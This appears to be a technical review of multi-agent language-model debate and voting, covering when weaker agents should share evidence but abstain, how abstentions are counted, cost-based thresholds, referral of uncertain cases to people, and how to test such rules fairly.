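The group does best when the weaker agents share what they know and then abstain from voting. Excluding them from the debate would lower the group's performance by 3.6 points, and letting them vote as well as speak would lower it by 12.8 points.

The result also depends on which agents change their answers. If the weaker agents adopt the strong agent's answer whenever no agent has a document, all three can vote and the group is still right 93.6% of the time. If the strong agent instead adopts the other two's answer whenever they agree against it, the group is right only 80.8% of the time, even if the strong agent casts the only vote, because abstaining at the end can't undo the weaker agents' influence during the debate.

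### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit of debate comes from the debate itself. They gave seven tests to five copies of one model and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent was right 72.1% of the time on average, the plain vote 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The gap between voting and debate with Qwen comes entirely from an arithmetic test. On the other six tests, the plain vote and the same form of debate were about level, at 73.2% and 73.4%.

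To explain such results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counts. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer.

Suppose an agent has three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. It then reads one answer from an equally good agent. That answer is right with probability 0.6, which raises the belief to 4/6, and wrong with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 3/6. The expected belief is

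0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. The same holds for any number of messages. If an agent has S counts and belief p, and reads n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected belief is (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Debate can move a particular group towards the truth or away from it, but on average it does neither.

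A vote taken after the debate can be less accurate than one taken before it. With these starting counts, a vote among five agents is right 68.3% of the time if they vote immediately. If they first read all five answers, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but a new vote is right only 66.7% of the time because the agents share the same evidence and their errors have become correlated.

The proof requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies of one model can meet this condition, but a mixed group does not. Suppose three agents with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 follow the same counting rule. Each gives its starting belief the weight of three answers, then reads the answers of all three agents. The average expected accuracy stays at 0.70, but the strong agent's falls from 0.90 to 0.80, while each weaker agent's rises from 0.60 to 0.65.

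### What confidence can add

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes one assumption in Choi and colleagues' counting model. Messages from more confident agents add more to the count, instead of every message adding one. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises, provided that more confident answers are more often right.

In the example above, suppose a right answer comes with enough confidence to add two counts, while a wrong answer adds only one. The expected belief rises from 0.60 to 0.63 (0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6). If the wrong answers are the confident ones, it falls to 0.57. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Debate can improve beliefs if the agents have some way to tell better messages from worse ones, but otherwise it leaves beliefs unchanged on average.

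A theory by Hu and colleagues (2025) suggests the same. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), the theory holds that debate can improve on the first vote if at least one agent starts with an answer that clearly fits the truth better than any alternative, and the other agents give that answer the weight it deserves.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to report a confidence score from 0 to 10 that matched how often they were right, rather than relying on the confidence that models state by default. They also trained the agents to use each other's scores when revising their answers. The following averages cover six sets of questions.

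| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with trained confidence scores | 75.5% | 70.9% |

Some of the gain may come from the training rather than from the confidence scores. When Zhu and colleagues trained agents to choose the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence, the result was about two points lower for Qwen and one point lower for Llama. Both versions of the debate started from deliberately varied answers. The comparison also leaves out a vote that weights the agents' first answers by their trained confidence, which might bring the same benefit without any debate.

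Sharing confidence scores helps less when agents haven't been trained to produce them. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested teams of agents on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others lie. Letting agents see one another's stated confidence brought only limited gains. The agents' reasoning ability and the variety of models in the team mattered most. Pressure from the majority made agents less likely to correct mistakes on their own.

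### How weaker and misled agents do harm

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had strong and weak models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) debate for two rounds. These models are now old, but they differ enough to make the pattern easy to see. The figures below are for MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which GPT-4o-mini, working alone, answered 82.6% of questions correctly.

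| Group | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral | 65.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini and two Llama | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| One Llama and two Mistral | 40.0% | 28.0% |

In the first group, giving the weak agents a vote lowered accuracy by 17 points compared with GPT-4o-mini alone, and letting them debate lowered it by another seven. Across seven mixed groups and three tests, debate lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 cases. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often gave up correct answers to agree with their peers.

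Debate raised the score of the group with two Llama agents by 3.0 points here and 4.4 points on grade-school mathematics. The Llama agents may have been good enough to recognize GPT-4o-mini's better arguments. But the group did no better than GPT-4o-mini alone on either test, so the designer would still have gained by letting GPT-4o-mini decide.

A capable agent can also be badly informed because it has read something false. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents but not others a misleading passage about the question. None of the agents was trying to deceive. Depending on the model and on how the group decided, groups of five agents answered 75% to 87% of 183 commonsense questions correctly when no agent had a misleading passage, and 37% to 58% when all five did. Two models had checked beforehand that the false passages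 for these questions supported the wrong answer.

Becker and colleagues also compared debate with a vote among three agents that never communicated, giving the false passage to the same number of agents in each. With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on questions of moral judgment it was 7 to 12 points worse. The two uninformed agents could outvote the misled one, but in a debate the misled agent could persuade them. When two or all three agents were misled, debate did better than the vote by up to 24 points, although Llama benefited on only some of the tests.

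Misled agents had more influence because they disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. When a misled agent spoke last, the other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. Misled agents were not unusually persuasive, since an uninformed agent changed its mind no more often when it disagreed with a misled agent than when it disagreed with another uninformed agent.

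Good evidence can spread in the same way. On the commonsense questions, giving a true and relevant passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving a false passage to one agent caused only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. Silencing the only agent with a document could therefore hurt the group a lot, even if that agent would be a poor voter.

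### How withheld dissent does harm

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model agents that privately disagree with the majority but say they agree. The outcome depends mainly on p, the probability that an agent is right before discussion, and on the withholding rate c, the probability that an agent states the majority's answer when its own is different.

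With probability a, an agent that hides its disagreement comes to believe the answer it stated. An agent that states its own view may reconsider when it sees others disagree. The net correction rate γ measures how much more often reconsidering moves the agent to the right answer than away from it.

Suppose almost everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. In each round, the number of agents that are right is multiplied by

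1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ.

The minority grows if open disagreement wins over more agents than conformity loses, that is, if (1 − c) × γ > c × a. The withholding rate must therefore be below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical rate is 0.55. If agents always come to believe what they say, a is 1 and the critical rate falls to 0.375. Below the critical rate, discussion can lead a group to the right answer even if most of its members start out wrong. Above it, the correct view dies out if only a small minority holds it, and whether the group ends up right depends on p.

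To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues used a hidden profile task, a design from psychology in which the group can find the right answer only by combining clues that different members hold. They tested nine language models with an instruction to answer honestly, with an instruction to value the group's cohesion, and with no instruction about conformity. Agents withheld more dissent when told to value cohesion, and the gain from discussion shrank as withholding rose above the critical rate. The same relation held on two other sets of questions but was unclear on a third, where reconsidering made agents less accurate on balance.

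Mansuri and colleagues then controlled the withholding rate directly in four models. Forcing agents to always withhold dissent removed nearly all the gain from discussion. Forcing them to never withhold it raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' public and private answers already matched. Telling agents to speak openly can therefore help only if they are withholding dissent.

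Models that reason at length before answering hid dissent less often, but they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private as well as in public. They gained more from discussion when their reasoning was switched off. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, although a weaker model, shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion.

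### Agreement that carries little evidence

More open discussion also has a drawback, because agents that read one another's views stop making independent errors. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured this in three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Three copies of a model either debated a question or each reconsidered it alone for the same number of rounds.

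After three rounds, debate was 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, though the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. Debate also left all three agents with the same wrong answer more often than reconsidering alone did, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended up unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

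Longer debates left the agents with almost no independence. After 12 rounds, the three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on questions where they had first disagreed, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. By then it hardly matters which of them abstains, because they are nearly always right or wrong together.

Agents in a debate often changed their minds before working through the question again. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages. Among agents that went on to change their answer in debate, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 13% to 35% of agents that changed their answer while working alone. An agent may therefore explain a change of mind after it has already decided, so its written explanation is weak evidence that it checked anything.

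Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) found in *POIROT* that reading others' opinions can also make private votes worse. Their agents had to work out which part of a system had caused a failure. Each agent reviewed its own work and the others', then voted privately. In one version the agents read all the reviews before voting, and in another they didn't.

The effect was largest in a simulated trading firm with 12 agents, where reading the reviews lowered accuracy by 49 points for two models and by 13 for a third. The firm's data contained a harmless oddity that most agents mentioned. When they voted independently, they usually named the real fault. After seeing how many others had mentioned the oddity, they also accused the analyst connected with it, who often ended up with the most support.

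Sharing the reviews had no significant effect on accuracy in the two other settings, a rehabilitation clinic and a collection of short tasks, but unanimous votes became more common in all nine combinations of model and setting. Letting the agents question one another recovered some of the loss in the trading firm but lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in the clinic.

The same study has some direct evidence on abstention. GPT-OSS 20B agents in the trading firm accused an average of 7.6 of the 15 components in each vote when they hadn't written a review first. After each had written its own review, 55% accused none, which amounts to abstaining, and 41% accused one. The group's accuracy rose from 37% to 67%. The remaining votes also became more precise, so abstention can explain only part of the gain.

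Separating evidence from opinion makes these findings easier to reconcile with Mansuri and colleagues' results. In the hidden profile task, agents had unique clues that the group needed. In the trading firm, agents shared their suspicions, and a common suspicion drew votes whether or not it explained the failure. A designer should encourage agents to share documents, calculations and specific doubts, but be more cautious about letting them see one another's conclusions.

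Removing the final answer from a message isn't enough to keep agents independent. In Batra and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning alone swayed other agents about twice as much as an answer alone. A persuasive argument from a weak agent can harm the group's decision as much as its vote, so agents should share evidence that others can check.

### Comparing the remedies

If agents vote privately before they communicate, the designer keeps a set of votes that the debate can't influence. In *POIROT*, the version with private reviews and no sharing beat a single model acting as judge in all nine combinations, by up to 50 points. The full version, with sharing and questioning, beat the single judge in eight.

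How the group reaches its final decision also matters. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. Becker and colleagues treated the last speaker's answer as the consensus. When one of three agents was misled, voting beat this rule by 6 to 13 points for every model on the moral questions and for one model on the commonsense questions. When all three were misled, the last speaker's answer did at least as well as voting.

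**Confidence scores and message filters.** A designer can attach a confidence score to each message or stop some messages from reaching the other agents. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested both. Its own method uses another model to keep the messages that disagree most with one another and with the majority, then passes them on unchanged with confidence scores and the result of the previous vote. The figures are averages over six sets of questions.

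| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 49.9% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 52.9% | 54.3% | 72.2% | 68.9% |
| Debate with confidence scores | 51.5% | 54.6% | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| Debate with only the more confident half of messages | 52.0% | 58.0% | 71.5% | 61.4% |
| Debate with the messages that disagree most | 55.9% | 64.0% | 74.4% | 71.1% |

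Using untrained confidence scores made little difference, and filtering by confidence made debate worse for three of the four models. Keeping disagreement beat the plain vote for every model, by 1.1 to 5.9 points. A low-confidence agent may be the only one to have noticed a problem, so a threshold that works for votes can be harmful when applied to messages. All the models in this test were small, and the best method combined three changes, so the gain may not come from the filter alone.

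Zhu and colleagues instead encouraged disagreement at the start by sampling ten answers and beginning the debate with the five that differed most. The right answer was among those five about 90% of the time, up from 79% for Qwen and 74% for Llama. The debate beat a plain vote by about one point on average, but needed twice as many initial answers.

**Debating only when needed.** Yoa and colleagues first have one agent, the leader, answer alone. If the leader seems unsure, judging by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer, another agent criticizes the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader still seems unsure, it can consult one or two more agents. The leader always makes the final decision.

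On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 86.4% with a vote of seven samples, 74.8% with ordinary debate and 87.2% with this method. The method solved only four more problems than the vote, but it used about 1,100 tokens per problem, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for debate. With GPT-4.1 mini, all the methods scored within about one percentage point of each other.

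A simpler trigger would be to start a debate only when the agents' first answers differ, since otherwise they have no competing answer to consider. Zhu and colleagues found that debate helped more when the first answers were more varied, but the correlation was very weak (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). This trigger would also miss any mistake that all the agents share, while starting a debate when the leader is in doubt might catch some of them.

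Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When every agent had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never helped, perhaps because the other agents had already settled on their answers.

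### A protocol for sharing without voting

These results suggest separating what an agent contributes to the debate from how much say it has in the decision. A less-informed agent should be able to correct a stronger one by producing evidence, but not by repeating an opinion or adding a vote.

1. Ask every agent for its answer, its confidence and its evidence before it reads any messages, and save the answers. *POIROT* supports private reviews and votes, but didn't test them together with the later steps.

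2. Let the strongest agent's answer stand if it is confident and nobody has evidence against it. Yoa and colleagues tested stopping when a leader is confident, but didn't check first whether other agents had contrary evidence.

3. Otherwise, ask all the agents to share their documents, calculations and doubts, including any that count against their own answer. Tell them to state disagreement openly. Mansuri and colleagues found that instructions can reduce withholding, but they didn't test whether asking for contrary evidence stops agents from sharing selectively.

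4. Warn the agents that sources may be wrong, and don't let the same agent always speak last. Becker and colleagues tested the warning. They also measured the advantage of speaking last, but not whether changing the order between rounds removes it.

5. If there are too many messages, drop repetitions before dissent. Nguyen and colleagues' results support this. Always keep a document that only one agent has, even if that agent has low confidence.

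6. Hold a second private vote among the agents above the participation threshold, while the others abstain. Set this threshold using answers given after debate, because debate makes errors more correlated and so raises the accuracy that additional voters need.

7. If the second vote gives a different answer from the first, check the document or calculation behind the change. If nothing new supports it, keep the first answer or refer the question to a person. None of these studies tested this check.

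Yoa and colleagues' method comes closest to testing the central idea, since the other agents advise the leader but have no vote. But those agents differed from the leader mainly in their prompts and sampling settings, and the researchers didn't select them for knowing less. Testing the protocol would require two versions of a debate, with the same weaker agents sharing the same evidence in both but voting in only one.

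## Counting abstentions and testing the rule

When some agents abstain, the designer has to decide how to count the remaining votes. Suppose nine agents review an item and five must approve it. If three abstain, the item still needs five approvals from the other six, so abstaining has the same effect as rejecting the item.

The cost can be large. The following figures assume that each agent judges items correctly 80% of the time and that errors are independent.

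| Agents voting | Approvals needed | Good items approved | Bad items approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Five | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Six | Five | 65.5% | 0.2% |
| Six | Four | 90.1% | 1.7% |

If the threshold stays at five, the group rejects about a third of good items. Lowering the threshold to four recovers most of them. For most of the good items the group still rejects, the vote is tied 3–3.

*Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system with this property. ChildSafeAds was a competition to label sponsored segments in YouTube videos for children by commercial type, product category and legal risk. The system had nine voters in three groups of three, and a label needed five votes. In the first version, one group specialized in rare labels and could never name a common one. A common label such as "physical goods" therefore needed votes from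 five of the other six voters.

The second version had no rare-label specialists and scored higher on all three tasks. Other voters changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting silence as opposition. A later version brought the specialists back for product categories as a fourth group, with a rule that a rare label could also pass if all three specialists and at least four of the nine regular voters chose it. The specialists' silence no longer counted against common labels. This version had the best product-category score in the competition, 0.824, but the nine regular voters alone had scored 0.820, and Steigerwald and colleagues consider the difference noise.

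### A share of votes cast or of all members

Suppose three of nine agents approve an item, one rejects it and five abstain. A simple majority requires more approvals than rejections, so the item passes. An absolute majority requires approval from more than half of all members, so the item fails. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, point out that members have no neutral option under an absolute majority, because abstaining and voting no have the same effect.

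Institutions use both approaches. Under the main rule in the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, at least 15 of 27 member states must vote in favor, and an abstention counts as a vote against. When the Council decides by unanimity, an abstention doesn't block the decision. A proposal with 14 states in favor and 13 abstaining would therefore fail under the main rule but could pass under unanimity, even though unanimity sounds stricter.

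*The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule* (Dougherty and Edward, 2010) found that simple majority did better under most conditions on four of five criteria when people voted sincerely, but that the two rules performed much more similarly when people voted strategically. In *Absolute Majority Rules* (2007), Vermeule prefers absolute majorities under plausible conditions, partly because they protect majorities from strategic behavior by minorities. Agents that share a goal and abstain for lack of information are closer to the sincere case, so the designer should normally count only the votes cast. Counting all members makes sense when an abstention suggests a problem, for example when every reviewer of a code change should be able to confirm that it works.

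A designer can also require a minimum margin between approvals and rejections, one of the options that Terzopoulou (2020) sets out in *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments*. This suits groups in which the number of voters changes from question to question. If good and bad items are equally common and independent voters all have accuracy p, the odds that the majority is right are

(p / (1 − p))^margin.

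A 2–0 vote is therefore as strong as a 5–3 vote, since both win by two. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time when it wins by one vote, 94.1% when it wins by two and 98.5% when it wins by three. Shared errors make these figures too high.

The tally should also separate abstentions from technical failures. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models and counted unreadable responses as rejections. When they reviewed 1,149 of these responses, they could classify only 150, of which 149 were approvals. The unreadable responses were too few to affect the main results much. In a small committee, though, one miscounted vote can decide the outcome, so the designer should retry a failed response before counting it as an abstention.

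### Ties, minimum turnout and empty votes

Abstention can leave an even number of voters and so produce ties. The designer can let the most accurate agent break a tie or treat it as a group refusal. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests querying more agents.

With more than two options, the leading answer may fall short of the threshold without being tied. When this happened for commercial type, the ChildSafeAds system chose the most common label, "physical goods", so a 4–3–2 vote produced that label even if it had received only two votes. Choosing the answer with the most votes would be more natural when each item has exactly one label, though it would have changed only three of 503 predictions. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) describes a system that instead discards a badly split vote and uses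 the answer from the model with the best record.

*Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) explains why no rule avoids the problem entirely. A designer might want a minority to be able to block a decision, both options to face the same threshold, and the group to reach a decision whenever one option has more votes. Any rule can satisfy at most two of these. If the threshold is above a simple majority, the designer must either name a default answer or let the group return no answer. A default is reasonable if one option is safer, such as leaving code unchanged, but otherwise returning no answer is less arbitrary.

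A minimum turnout prevents one or two agents from deciding the outcome alone, but it can also make a rejection help an item pass. Suppose at least five of nine agents must vote, four approve an item and four abstain. If the ninth agent rejects the item, turnout reaches five and it passes 4–1, but if that agent abstains, it fails. Laruelle and Valenciano describe the same problem in parliaments, where opponents can sometimes defeat a proposal only by staying away. Requiring a minimum number of approvals instead avoids this problem. If an item needs at least four approvals and more approvals than rejections, a rejection can never help it pass.

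The designer also needs a rule for questions on which every agent abstains. Agents tend to find the same questions hard, so this happens more often than it would if they abstained independently. Suppose five agents each abstain on 40% of questions. If they do so independently, all five abstain on only 1% of questions. If each agent instead abstains on 90% of the hardest 30% of questions and on about 19% of the rest, the average is still 40%, but all five abstain on about 18%. If the system must answer, it can use the best agent's withheld answer, which still helps if that agent is right more often than chance. If the system can refuse, it should usually pass these questions to a person.

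### When the group should refuse

The group should refuse when a mistake would cost more, on average, than asking someone else. Let P be the probability that the group's answer is right, L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of a referral. If the person is always right, the group should answer when

P > 1 − c / L.

If a referral costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $40, the group should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If the person who takes the referral is wrong 3% of the time, the cut-off falls to 92%. The designer can estimate the group's chance of being right separately for each vote split. For example, if past 5–0 votes were right 97% of the time and 4–1 votes 91%, the group should answer only when it is unanimous.

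A vote can help show which answers are reliable even if it barely improves accuracy. *VERDICT* (2026) tested four programs that read chemical structures from images. When the group had to answer every time, its accuracy on four sets of real documents ranged from 0.6 points below that of the best program to 3.4 points above it. Agreement among the programs still helps show which readings are reliable.

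Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues studied what happens when an ensemble answers only if enough samples agree. They define "trust" as the share of its answers that are right, and "yield" as the share of questions it answers. They prove that raising the threshold can never increase the number of right answers or the yield. It can increase trust, but only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

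In one test, 50 samples from Llama 3 70B answered multiplication problems without showing their work. Trust rose from 61% to 88% as the threshold became stricter. In another test, samples from Llama 3 8B extracted three facts from 500 heart-surgery reports. Trust rose from 94% to 98% for how well the heart pumps, from 85% to 94% for the severity of a narrowed valve, and from 70% to 93% for the severity of a leaking one. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the loss of yield relatively modest, but whether it is worthwhile depends on what a referral costs.

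A strict threshold works less well on questions that mislead most samples. The next figures are for nine samples answering two-option questions. Each sample is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and the samples' errors are independent within each kind of question.

| Votes needed | Questions answered | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 100% | 80% |
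| Seven | 91% | 84% |
| Nine | 34% | 92% |

Requiring unanimity leaves two thirds of questions unanswered, and 8% of the answers given are still wrong. Almost all of those mistakes come from the misleading questions, where the samples agree on the wrong answer.

### Referring a debate's unclear cases to a person

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use the agents' probabilities to decide when to refer a question. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a set of possible answers instead of one. It works in four steps:

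1. Three models debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds. In each round, every model states a probability for each option.
2. The system averages the three models' probabilities for each option.
3. On questions with known answers, the designer records one minus the average probability of the right option. A high score means that the models gave the right answer little support. These scores determine a cut-off.
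4. On a new question, the system keeps every option that meets the cut-off. If one option remains, the system gives that answer. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose the designer has 99 questions with known answers and wants the set to include the right answer at least 95% of the time. The cut-off is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the system keeps every option with an average probability of at least 0.08. Probabilities of 0.93, 0.04 and 0.03 leave one option, so the system answers. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 leave three, so a person decides.

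The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the new question's right answer among the 99 earlier scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 95 at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the models' probabilities aren't calibrated.

The guarantee holds on average across questions, in a debate round the designer chose in advance. Accuracy can still be below 95% on a particular subject, or on the questions the system answers by itself. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets contain one option and the right answer is missing from 50 sets. If all 50 are among the single-option sets, the system is right on only 90% of the questions it answers. The guarantee also doesn't cover a system that stops debating as soon as one option remains. If the models or the kinds of question change, the designer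 must recalculate the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 questions in eight subjects. After the last round, the models all agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions. The method kept more than one option on 81.9% of these, so it would have referred about 480 wrong answers to a person. It also kept more than one option on 31.9% of the 3,434 questions where the models all agreed on the right answer, which would have led to about 1,100 unnecessary referrals.

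Results varied widely by subject. In law, the method flagged 97.5% of unanimous wrong answers but also 95.9% of unanimous right ones. The models sometimes gave the right answer almost no probability, so the system had to keep options with probabilities as low as 0.3%. It kept an average of 6.9 of the ten options, which gives a reviewer little help. In mathematics, the method flagged only 11.4% of unanimous wrong answers. The models were already right about 95% of the time, so the system could meet its 95% target without catching most of their mistakes.

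A much simpler rule, which refers a question whenever the highest average probability is below 0.95, did nearly as well. It caught 79.4% of unanimous wrong answers and also referred 26.8% of unanimous right ones. The conformal method is still useful if the designer needs the guarantee or a list of plausible answers for the reviewer. Both rules require the debate, which takes 12 model calls per question.

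### When one mistake costs more than the other

A committee that approves code or checks facts can make two kinds of mistake, approving a bad item or rejecting a good one. Li and Hai combine their costs with how common each kind of item is:

κ = (share of bad items × cost of approving one) / (share of good items × cost of rejecting one).

The committee's loss is then

(share of good items rejected) + κ × (share of bad items approved).

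Raising the threshold from k approvals to k + 1 affects only the items with exactly k approvals. It reduces the loss if

Pr(k approvals, if good) < κ × Pr(k approvals, if bad).

Suppose 20% of items are bad and approving a bad one causes 40 times the loss of rejecting a good one, so κ is 10. Nine independent agents are each right 80% of the time on both kinds of item. A good item is four times as likely as a bad one to get exactly five approvals, which is below κ, and 64 times as likely to get exactly six, which is above it. The best threshold is therefore six approvals, with a loss of 0.116, compared with 0.215 for five and 0.265 for seven.

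If some agents abstain, the designer can state the rule as a margin of approvals over rejections. Each approval multiplies the odds that the item is good by four and each rejection divides them by four. The item needs a margin of at least two, which multiplies the odds by 16. Six voters can approve it 4–2, but nine need at least 6–3 because 5–4 is a margin of only one.

Shared errors can change the best threshold, especially if agents make mistakes together more often on bad items than on good ones. Suppose nine agents each approve good items 80% of the time, independently. One bad item in ten has a flaw that almost no agent can detect, so each agent approves it 98% of the time. Each agent approves the other bad items only 10% of the time. An 8–1 vote to approve is about 20 times as likely for a good item as for a bad one, but a 9–0 vote is only 1.6 times as likely. Unanimous approval is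 weaker evidence that an item is good because items with the hard-to-detect flaw usually receive it.

Li and Hai tested thresholds on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, finding errors in mathematical solutions, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations from the odd-numbered items, chose thresholds for values of κ from 0.25 to 4, and measured losses on the even-numbered items.

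| How the committee chose its threshold | Average loss, multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Based on costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Based on costs and measured correlations | 50.77 |

Choosing a threshold by cost and correlation reduced the loss by 15.7%, and 82% of that reduction came from accounting for costs. Accounting for correlations reduced the loss by a smaller amount, 1.73 units (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33), although it changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. For committees of repeated samples from one model, the loss fell by only 2.0% because their votes were nearly identical.

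The models had to reply with one word and could not abstain, so the savings may differ for agents that reason first or stay silent when unsure. The test items also came from the same four datasets as the items used to set the thresholds. A designer with plenty of labeled items can skip the correlation model, calculate the loss at each possible threshold, and check the best one on new items.

### Testing the abstention rule

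A threshold can look good just because the designer tuned it to a particular set of questions. In the ChildSafeAds competition, lowering the threshold for legal-risk labels from five votes to four raised the score from 0.715 to 0.732 on the 504 development items. On the hidden test, the four-vote version scored 0.648 and the five-vote version 0.651.

Steigerwald and colleagues also split the development items in half and ranked 300 candidate groups on each half. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.06 for commercial type, 0.03 for product category and 0.37 for legal risk. The group that ranked first on one half often did so because of the particular videos in that half.

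A fair test of an abstention rule needs new questions and strong alternatives:

1. Divide the labeled questions into one set for choosing the rule and another for the final test. Keep related questions together, such as those about the same document. ChildSafeAds put all videos from a channel in the same set.

2. Use the first set to choose the participation threshold, the tally rule, the tie-breaker and the response to an empty vote. Choose the best single agent and the voting weights on this set too.

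3. On the second set, compare the abstention rule with the best single agent, an equal vote and a weighted vote. Give each the same computing budget. If the abstention rule queries five agents, for example, let the best agent use the same budget to answer several times or reason for longer. Include the cost of agents that work out an answer and then withhold it.

4. Add a version that removes the same number of votes at random from each question. If it does as well as the abstention rule, the rule isn't identifying the votes that do harm.

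5. If the group can refuse, compare total costs instead of accuracy. Suppose one rule answers 900 of 1,000 questions with 45 mistakes, and another answers 700 with 14 mistakes. With referrals at $2 and mistakes at $40, they cost $2,000 and $1,160. If mistakes cost only $5, the first rule is cheaper, at $425 against $670.

To compare two rules that answer every question, the designer should count the answers that differ in correctness. Suppose the abstention rule fixes 40 of the equal vote's mistakes on 1,000 questions and breaks 25 of its right answers. Accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. The other 935 questions don't help decide which rule is better, because both rules are right or both are wrong. If the rules were equally good, fixes and breaks would be equally likely, and the test statistic would be

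z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken) = 15 / √65 ≈ 1.9.

This falls just short of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 points, so the test hasn't established an improvement. If the true rates of fixes and breaks match those in this sample, the designer would need about 2,300 questions for an 80% chance of a significant result.

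The designer should choose the main comparison before looking at the results. If the first test is inconclusive, the designer should decide how many new questions to use and then collect a new set of that size, instead of adding questions until z passes 1.96.

### Warning signs in use

An abstention rule can pass its test and still fail later, when the questions or the models change. The designer should keep a log of every vote, including withheld answers, and look for these signs:

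- Abstentions are concentrated in one kind of question. In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), ten open models nearly always gave a readable answer to multiple-choice questions, but on forensic tasks they left between 25% and 97% of questions unanswered. A group of such models could look well staffed on average and have almost no voters for one kind of work.

- Agents fall silent for reasons unrelated to doubt. On the multiple-choice questions in the same study, the main cause of missing votes was a length limit that cut off the models' reasoning. One model lost 10% of its answers this way. Raising the limit would be a better response than treating the agent as less informed.

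- A few agents decide almost everything. If one of five agents votes on 95% of questions and the others each vote on 20%, independently, the first agent is the only voter on 39% of questions. The designer should check its accuracy on those questions separately.

- Agents often agree on wrong answers. In Wang and colleagues' debates, unanimous answers were right only 85% of the time. A system that refers only disputed questions would never reveal this, so a person should also check a random sample of the unanimous ones.

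- Withheld answers are often right when the group is wrong. The threshold may then be too high, or an agent may have become more accurate since the designer set it.

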